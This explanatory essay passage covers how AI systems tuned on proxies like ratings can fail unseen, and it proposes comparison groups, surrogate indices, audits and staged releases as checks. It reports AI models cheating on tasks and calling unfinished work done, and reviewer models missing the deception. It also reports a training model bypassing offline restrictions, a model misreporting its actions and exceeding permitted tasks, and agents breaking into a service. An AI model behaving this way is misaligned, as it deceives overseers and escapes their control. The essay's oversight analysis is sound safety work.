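The appeal to consequences relies on the idea that an evaluator's mistakes don't change what happens next. That remains true in the story, but people learn what happened only from the outcome record, which a machine can change. Suppose the support company lets its assistant merge duplicate complaints and rewards it for keeping the number of open complaints low. Training could then teach the assistant to merge complaints that only look alike. If it merged a complaint about a double charge into a closed case, the charge would still be on the customer's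 bank statement, but the company's records would show the complaint as closed.

In this example, the customer still has her statement and her bank has its own records, so an assistant that can edit one database controls very little of the evidence. The ending Christiano describes requires machines to control nearly all of the evidence, which is one reason to think it would need systems far more capable than the support assistant.

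### Whether other AI systems would expose the problem

AI systems could also reveal failures. If people reward any system that exposes a fraud, a fraudulent factory would have to deceive every other system that could gain from reporting it. That could work well as long as people can check the reports. But in Christiano's story, auditors trained to reassure people find nothing wrong, while auditors trained to be suspicious always insist that something is wrong but can't demonstrate it in a way anyone understands. People who can't tell which auditor is right can't reward the honest one, so they would be training both to be convincing.

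The researcher Carl Shulman raised a related objection in the discussion of Christiano's 2019 essay. He thinks a half-failed state would be unstable, and he expects it to end quickly in either a recovery or a takeover. People with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI, and then to undo damage such as websites that manipulate users for clicks. If they had already lost the power to undo the damage, they would go on to lose nearly all control.

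Earlier in the same discussion, Christiano argued that most ways of corrupting sensors would leave early hints that a weaker AI system could recognise, so training would discourage such tampering. He expected this protection to fail eventually, but quite late. He also thought that AI systems might openly take over perhaps a year or so after things went wrong, in which case people would see the failure too late to do anything about it.

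*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in April 2026, describes one researcher's experience that bears on whether today's AI systems reliably expose one another's faults. He had used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on long, difficult tasks, often with one instance of a model reviewing another's work. The models often skipped the harder parts of a task and then described it as finished. On some kinds of very hard task, Opus 4.6 cheated more than half the time.

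The reviewing models assessed straightforward work reasonably well. On harder work, they sometimes accepted a misleading write-up, occasionally even when the researcher had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Attempts that cheated achieved less but often looked better, so a reviewer's score could be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress. In one case, the researcher had several instances work on the same problem and asked another to combine their methods, one of which was blatant cheating. The combining model didn't point this out, and he wasted time improving the combined method. When he finally asked about cheating, the model immediately confirmed it.

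In another case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The model added new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests all passed, because the code they checked hadn't changed. When he tried the program himself, it didn't work.

These failures surfaced because he tested the results and asked direct questions. This supports Shulman to some extent, since the models usually admitted the problem when asked. But the reviewers were least reliable when he needed them most, on work he couldn't easily check himself. Redwood Research also says the evidence is limited, because it comes mostly from one person with unusual working habits, who often had to guess whether a model was misleading him or had made a mistake. He doesn't think the models were pursuing a plan to deceive.

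The researcher gives these visible problems about a 70% chance of shrinking greatly within a year and about a 45% chance of virtually disappearing. He expects slower progress on less visible failures, with similar problems persisting on tasks so hard to check that human experts disagree about them.

Christiano doesn't present his 2021 story as the most likely outcome. In it, alignment is somewhat harder than he expects, and the result is worse than he expects even though society handles AI more competently than he expects. In the 2019 discussion, he mainly expected people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He suspects that a real society would be less competent than the story's, and that AI systems would openly steal and commit fraud much earlier. That would be unpleasant, but people would know about it. In the story, people have become so good at eliminating visible failures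 that only invisible ones remain.

### Losing influence in a growing economy

People could also lose control without any fraud or tampering. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions can't function without people. For example, shops sell coffee that customers like because customers have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work.

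AI could weaken both reasons at once. If machines do most work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on human workers and managers will lose business to those that don't. Wages then make up a smaller share of the economy, so people have less influence through what they buy. A state funded by taxing AI companies needs its citizens less, so it has less reason to listen to them. Companies that have grown rich through AI can spend money persuading voters and politicians not to interfere.

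Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous but lose influence over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy or food because machines can use the same resources more profitably.

Relative disempowerment could look like success. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income as pay. Suppose an economy of 100 units grows tenfold while that share falls to 12%. Workers' total income doubles, from 60 units to 120, while the rest of the economy grows from 40 units to 880. Reports of national output and household income would both be excellent. As in the twenty-unit example, growth makes up for people's smaller share, at least compared with what they had before.

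Some of this decline would be visible, however. Government statisticians publish labour's share of national income, and a fall from 60% to 12% would be impossible to miss. How far the economy and the state still respond to what people want would be much harder to measure. A pensioner who owns shares in AI companies may receive a generous income but have no influence over what they do. Whether he has lost anything also depends on what he values, since some people would happily exchange influence for comfort.

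Absolute disempowerment would be obvious, because people notice when they can't afford food. In the past, this has strictly limited how badly an institution could treat people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even terrible regimes have depended on human workers and soldiers, and systems have eventually collapsed when they failed to meet basic human needs. If machines did the work and fighting, people could still see the failure, but their hardship would no longer threaten the system that caused it.

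The argument is weaker on how certain this outcome is. A state could give its citizens a share of AI profits while they still have the votes to demand one. Norway was an established democracy when it began to earn large oil revenues, and it has used them largely for the public's benefit. Other states with oil money have neglected most of their citizens. So it may matter a great deal whether people secure a share before institutions stop needing them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could try this, but expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence the state supposed to restrain them.

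*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumption, shared by such gradual scenarios, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. A financial crash, a war or a major accident could interrupt that progress. The interruption might show people how dependent they had become in time to change course, but it could just as easily make them hurry to restore the systems they relied on.

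### Failures that people see and leave uncorrected

A society can stay on a bad path for reasons other than ignorance. Sam Clarke, in a 2020 commentary on Christiano's essay, describes five mechanisms that could lock people in. Each could also operate among companies that use support assistants tuned on ratings:

- Short-term incentives and collective action problems: every company knows that ratings reward bad advice, but the first to abandon them will look worse than its rivals in published rankings.
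- Regulatory capture: companies that profit from expensive tariffs persuade the regulator to accept high ratings as proof of fair treatment.
- Genuine ambiguity: bills and ratings both rise, and experts disagree about whether customers are paying too much or paying for better service.
- Dependency and loss of skills: the companies have let go of the staff who understood billing, so nobody can take over from the assistants.
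- Opposition to reducing the systems' influence: people who benefit from the assistants, or have grown attached to them, resist any attempt to restrict them.

Four of the five problems can persist even when everyone agrees on the facts, and genuine ambiguity is the exception. Climate change is an example. Scientists have measured atmospheric carbon dioxide continuously since 1958, and it has continued to rise. More precise measurements would have done little to reduce emissions, because the main obstacles were cost, competition between countries and the influence of the fossil fuel industry.

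One kind of failure can turn into the other. A company that dismisses its billing experts loses the people best able to judge whether the assistant gives good advice, so it can no longer verify a problem it once understood. A regulator that accepts ratings as evidence may stop collecting other evidence. In Christiano's story, people can at first see roughly what is going wrong, but any country that stopped the machines alone would fall behind its rivals. By the time countries might agree to stop together, people no longer understand what is going wrong.

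Better measurement helps to the extent that the problem comes from ignorance. If the support company still employs people who can correct a tariff and would lose little by changing its targets, evidence that customers are overpaying could be enough to prompt a correction. If it has dismissed those people and depends on the extra revenue, its managers could accept every finding of a perfect audit and still change nothing.

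## Acting before the consequences are known

Suppose the support company is still willing and able to correct its assistant. It must decide whether to release a new version, tuned on ratings, before anyone can know how the chats will turn out. If the ratings are a good guide, waiting will leave customers without a better assistant. The company therefore needs to estimate how much harm a failure could do before somebody stopped it.

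### A release decision in numbers

The company plans to use the new version for 100 weeks. If the proxy is sound, it expects to gain 40 a week over the old version, in thousands of dollars. If the proxy has failed, it expects to lose 400 a week, counting the harm to customers, until the failure surfaces and it restores the old version. It puts the chance that the proxy is sound at 80%. If a failure would last L weeks, then:

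expected value = 0.8 × 100 × 40 − 0.2 × 400 × L = 3,200 − 80L

So the release pays on average only if failures surface within 40 weeks.

L is an average over every kind of failure, and a failure that never surfaces lasts the full 100 weeks. If two-thirds of failures surface after ten weeks and the rest never do, L is 40 and the release breaks even. A manager who assumed that any failure would surface within ten weeks would have calculated an expected value of 2,400.

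Restoring the old version doesn't undo every loss. If a failure also causes an irreversible loss of 10,000, the expected value of the release falls by a further 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,000, to 1,200 − 80L, which is positive only if failures surface in less than 15 weeks. If the irreversible loss were 16,000 or more, the expected value wouldn't be positive even if the failure surfaced at once.

The 80% is a guess, but its accuracy matters less when failures surface quickly. If failures take ten weeks to surface and do no irreversible harm, the release has a positive expected value as long as the proxy is more likely than not to be sound. If they never surface, the company has to be at least 91% sure that the proxy is sound. Each week cut from L adds $80,000 to the expected value, so the company could reasonably spend up to that much on better monitoring for each week it saves.

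### Keeping a comparison group

The company can keep some randomly chosen customers on the old assistant. It has to choose them before the release, because once everyone has switched, there is nobody left to compare against.

Google used comparison groups to find out whether its search adverts were making people less willing to click on adverts in future. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains why running a test for longer isn't enough. Showing more adverts changes the number of clicks immediately, and that immediate effect varies with the season and with other changes to the system. This variation can easily hide a slow change in people's habits.

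To solve this, they showed both groups the same adverts once the treatment ended, usually after about three months. Any remaining difference between the groups had to come from what people had seen before. To follow the change as it happened, they also showed the extra adverts to a new random group each day and compared these people with those who had seen the extra adverts all along. Both groups saw the same adverts that day and differed only in what they had seen on earlier days.

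Hohnhold and colleagues found strong long-term effects among smartphone users, and Google cut the number of adverts in its mobile search by about half over two years. They report that the cut was good for both the business and users, although short tests might have suggested that showing more adverts would make more money.

The support company could similarly give both groups the same assistant for a month after they have used different versions for a year. If customers who had used the new version then missed more billing errors than the others, that version had probably made them less careful about checking their bills.

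*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts, most of them from online platforms, largely agreed that an effect seen in a short comparison rarely reverses in a longer one. The exceptions include changes to the quality of content. Facebook kept a random group of users on a ranking system with fewer safeguards against clickbait and similar material. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of the comparison group.

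An assistant that gives quick, pleasing answers seems closer to these cases than to an ordinary layout change. The general reassurance also rests on a skewed sample, because companies usually stop trials that have very bad early results and save long comparisons for their most important changes. Sigerson and colleagues therefore say that systematic evidence is scarce.

An effect can also grow a lot without changing direction. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, assigned almost 35 million listeners on the music service Pandora to nine levels of advertising and kept them there for 21 months. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. If the support company's weekly loss turned out to be 800 instead of 400, it could withstand only 20 weeks of failure.

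A comparison group is useful only while it stays comparable. The company will want to update the new assistant, so after a year the experiment measures a series of versions rather than the one first released. The company may also stop maintaining the old assistant. A comparison between customers also can't detect a harm that affects both groups equally. If the company dismisses its billing experts because the new assistant seems to do their work, customers in the comparison group lose access to them too.

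### Forecasting with a surrogate index

A comparison group shows a two-year effect only after two years. A surrogate index forecasts the effect from several early measures. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine an experiment, which shows how a treatment changed the early measures, with older records, which show what later happened to people with similar measures:

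1. In the older records, estimate the average later outcome Y for people with early measures s and background characteristics x. This estimate is the index, μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].
2. Use the index to predict the later outcome of everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average prediction for the control group from the average for the treated group.

If the experiment assigned people at random, the estimated effect is:

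E[μ(S, X) | treated] − E[μ(S, X) | control]

In the simplest version, each early measure has a fixed weight. Suppose that in the support company's records, each extra percentage point of repeat contacts goes with two-year customer retention that is 0.4 points lower, and each extra point of billing errors with retention that is 0.6 points lower. If the new assistant reduces repeat contacts by 2 points but raises billing errors by 3, the forecast change in retention is 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.6 = −1 point.

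The method requires random assignment, or something equivalent, and two further assumptions. The first is that the early measures capture every way the treatment affects the later outcome, which is the most demanding of Prentice's conditions. The second is that these measures predict the later outcome equally well in the experiment and in the older records, which Athey and colleagues call comparability.

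Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomised trial in Riverside County had found that the programme raised the average employment rate over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside and built an index from the records of 13,725 people in three other places. Using only the first six quarters of data on work, earnings and benefits, the index predicted an effect of 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters would last would have given a prediction of 11.7 points, which was too high because the effect later faded.

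This is an impressive result, but nobody could have known in 1990 that six quarters of data were enough. With one quarter, the index predicted only 1.1 points. Athey and colleagues also prove that nobody can test the method's assumptions when the treatment is recorded in one set of data and the later outcome in the other, which is when people need a forecast. They could run the tests because they had the full data, and the six-quarter index passed the test for capturing the programme's effects but failed the test for comparability. Without the assumption that the early measures captured all the programme's effects, the data were consistent with any effect from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4.

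Other tests have had mixed results. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that, after the first month, estimates from an index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared 14-day forecasts with 63-day results in 200 experiments at Netflix. The conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, but agreement is easier to achieve if most changes make no detectable difference. The forecasts identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that had a clear benefit at 63 days.

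*Estimating long term treatment effects* applied the method to nine long trials in development economics and found that it underestimated positive effects by an average of 0.05 standard deviations. The researchers suggest treating a forecast as a reasonable lower bound on the benefit. That would do little to reassure the support company, because if the index falls short by missing some of the ways a treatment works, it could also underestimate harm.

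An index can also overestimate a benefit. Customers who like a company may both rate it highly and stay for years, so ratings will look like a cause of loyalty in the records. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that hidden causes of this kind can even produce the surrogate paradox, with early engagement rising while long-term retention falls.

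Goodhart's law applies here too. A participant in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe gave the example of a company where people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. If the company starts sending everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise, but it may no longer predict activity on day 60. So the support company shouldn't tune the assistant to raise the index. It can treat a bad forecast as a reason to stop, but it should keep monitoring even if the forecast is good.

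### Random deep audits

An audit can find problems that both a comparison and a forecast would miss, because a reviewer can look at things the company doesn't routinely record, such as a customer's other accounts or the tariff that would have suited her.

If a problem affects a share p of chats, the chance that n random chats contain no example is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the company needs to audit about 3/p chats, which is 300 for a problem that affects one chat in a hundred and 3,000 for one in a thousand. If reviewers recognise the problem only half the time, the company needs to audit twice as many. At $100 per chat, an audit of 300 would cost $30,000, well under the $80,000 that the company would gain on average by ending failures a week sooner.

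The old assistant made mistakes too, so the company needs to audit the old assistant's chats for comparison. By the sample-size rule, it would have to audit about 1,200 chats with each version to reliably tell a problem rate of 4% from one of 2%.

The company should choose the chats at random after they close, so that neither the assistant nor the staff can prepare for the audit as Volkswagen's software did for the laboratory test. An audit after six months can't catch a problem any earlier, so it makes sense to examine some chats after 30 days and others much later. A reviewer with a fixed list of questions will find only the problems on the list, so some reviewers could instead call customers who never complained and ask what happened.

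### Releasing in stages

A company can limit the harm by giving the new version to only a few customers at first. If failures would take 50 weeks to surface, releasing it to everyone immediately has an expected value of 3,200 − 80 × 50 = −800. The company could instead give the new version to 10% of customers for 20 weeks, audit the results and release it to everyone if the audit finds nothing wrong. If the proxy is sound, the company gains 20 × 4 + 80 × 40 = 3,280. If the proxy has failed, the company loses 20 × 40 = 800 during the trial. Suppose the audit catches three-quarters of failures, and the rest surface 50 weeks after the full release, each adding a loss of 20,000. The average loss from a failure is then 800 + 0.25 × 20,000 = 5,800.

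expected value = 0.8 × 3,280 − 0.2 × 5,800 = 1,464

Going slowly turns a bad decision into a good one here if the audit catches most failures. The audit can't catch a harm that takes a year to appear. The smallest effect that a trial with a tenth of the customers can detect is about three times as large as the smallest that a full release could. Some failures become obvious only at full scale, as the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update did.

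The company should write its stopping rule before the trial starts, specifying the measure, the limit, the dates of the checks and the person who can switch the assistant off. Without a rule, managers who have spent months on a release can usually find a reason to discount a warning, as OpenAI discounted its expert testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update.

More frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. If the company runs a 5% significance test every two weeks for 20 weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Requiring significance at about the 1% level in each test brings the overall chance back to 5%. But the company may prefer a less strict threshold, because it loses 40 a week by stopping a good assistant and 400 a week by keeping a bad one.

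Harm continues until someone acts on the warning. On 20 September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training bypassed restrictions meant to keep it offline and accessed a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. Medicines have often stayed on sale for years after the first published report of harm. A company that wants to know how long it would take to act should practise switching back to the previous version.

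### When learning from outcomes is enough

Each of these tools except testing before release lets some harm happen first. That is acceptable when an AI system's decisions are what Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* calls low-stakes, meaning that any small group of decisions matters little and people care only about the system's average performance over a long time. Developers can then keep retraining the system on what happened, because the mistakes it makes before each correction do little harm.

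*Low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of notes on the idea, describes the condition in terms of two quantities. One is the delay before developers can train on new data, perhaps one to three months, and the other is the most harm that any single action can do. Multiplying them gives a simple limit:

harm before correction ≤ decisions made during the delay × worst harm per decision

If the support assistant handles 10,000 chats a month, can't do more than $50 of harm in any one chat, and the company corrects the assistant's mistakes within three months, the harm before correction is at most $1.5 million. The company can lower this limit by restricting what the assistant may do without a person's approval.

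For this to work, the delay has to include the time a problem takes to come to light. If expensive tariffs take three years to come to light, monthly retraining doesn't help, and the limit rises to $18 million. Christiano uses the low-stakes case to separate the problem of finding a good objective from that of making a system pursue it reliably, so a bad objective is still a problem when the stakes are low. An assistant that the company retrains every month on ratings will get better at earning ratings, even if no single chat does much harm.

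Some decisions fall outside the condition altogether:

- An assistant cancels the phone line that a customer's medical alarm depends on. One chat can cost a life, and no later correction helps.
- An update makes every copy of the assistant close a certain type of account. Thousands of customers could lose their records in an hour, before anyone has looked at a single outcome.
- A company dismisses its billing experts a few at a time. Each dismissal seems minor and reversible, but after some years nobody remains who could train their replacements.
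- A system becomes able to prevent people from correcting it, as Byrnes fears.

For decisions like the first two, people have to rely on evaluation before they act, even though evaluators can be wrong. The company could also choose not to give the assistant the power to cancel phone lines.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, before the public had used it. The company had planned to release the model in October as part of ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model behaved more deceptively in the company's tests than the previous one. In some tests, it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems,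 said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also improved in one respect, as it was less likely to stop before finishing a difficult task. A company that judged models only by how many tasks they completed might well have preferred this one. That resembles a proxy failure, but OpenAI had not yet found what caused the decline, so there is no good evidence that a particular training measure was responsible.

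The decision shows that an evaluation can stop a release without customers first being harmed. OpenAI can't confirm that the evaluation was right, though, because it can't observe what GPT-6.1 would have done for hundreds of millions of users, just as the court never learns whether a detained defendant would have come back. Earlier consequences also gave the company good reason to test whether a new model stayed within its permissions, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

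Test results can be hard to interpret, too. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra on simulated cybersecurity tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unauthorised software supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests left out OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the institute warned that the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have influenced its behaviour. A model might behave better in an apparent test than in real use, or it might take more risks because nothing seems to be at stake. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so even after a worrying result, someone has to decide how much risk to accept.

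Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later. The company had also recently resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access. The improvements Bloomberg describes are in professional work such as financial modelling, so they aren't evidence that the new model is better at staying within its permissions.

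### A checklist for the support assistant

Before the release:

1. Write down what customers should get: a problem that stays solved, and the cheapest tariff that suits them.
2. List the ways in which ratings could rise while customers get less of this. For each one, estimate how many weeks it would take to surface and how likely it is never to surface.
3. Calculate the expected value with those estimates. Count a silent failure for the whole life of the release.
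4. List everything the assistant can do that nobody could undo. Remove those powers or require a person's approval.
5. Audit about 1,200 of the old assistant's chats as a baseline.
6. Choose customers at random to stay on the old assistant for at least a year, and keep the staff who can run it.
7. Write the stopping rule, name the person who can use it, and time a practice switch back to the old version.

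During a 20-week trial with 10% of customers:

8. Audit random chats after 30 days and again after 90, with the customer's bills, accounts and tariff options open.
9. Telephone some customers who didn't complain.
10. Compare billing errors, repeat contacts and departures with those of the comparison group. Stop if they cross the limit, even if ratings are excellent.

After the full release:

11. Continue the audits, and examine some chats after six months.
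12. Use what the audits find to change what supervisors approve, but don't train the assistant directly on the audit scores.
13. After a year, give both groups the same assistant for a month and look for differences in how they behave.
14. Repeat the calculation whenever the assistant gains a new power or the company lets go of people who could replace it.
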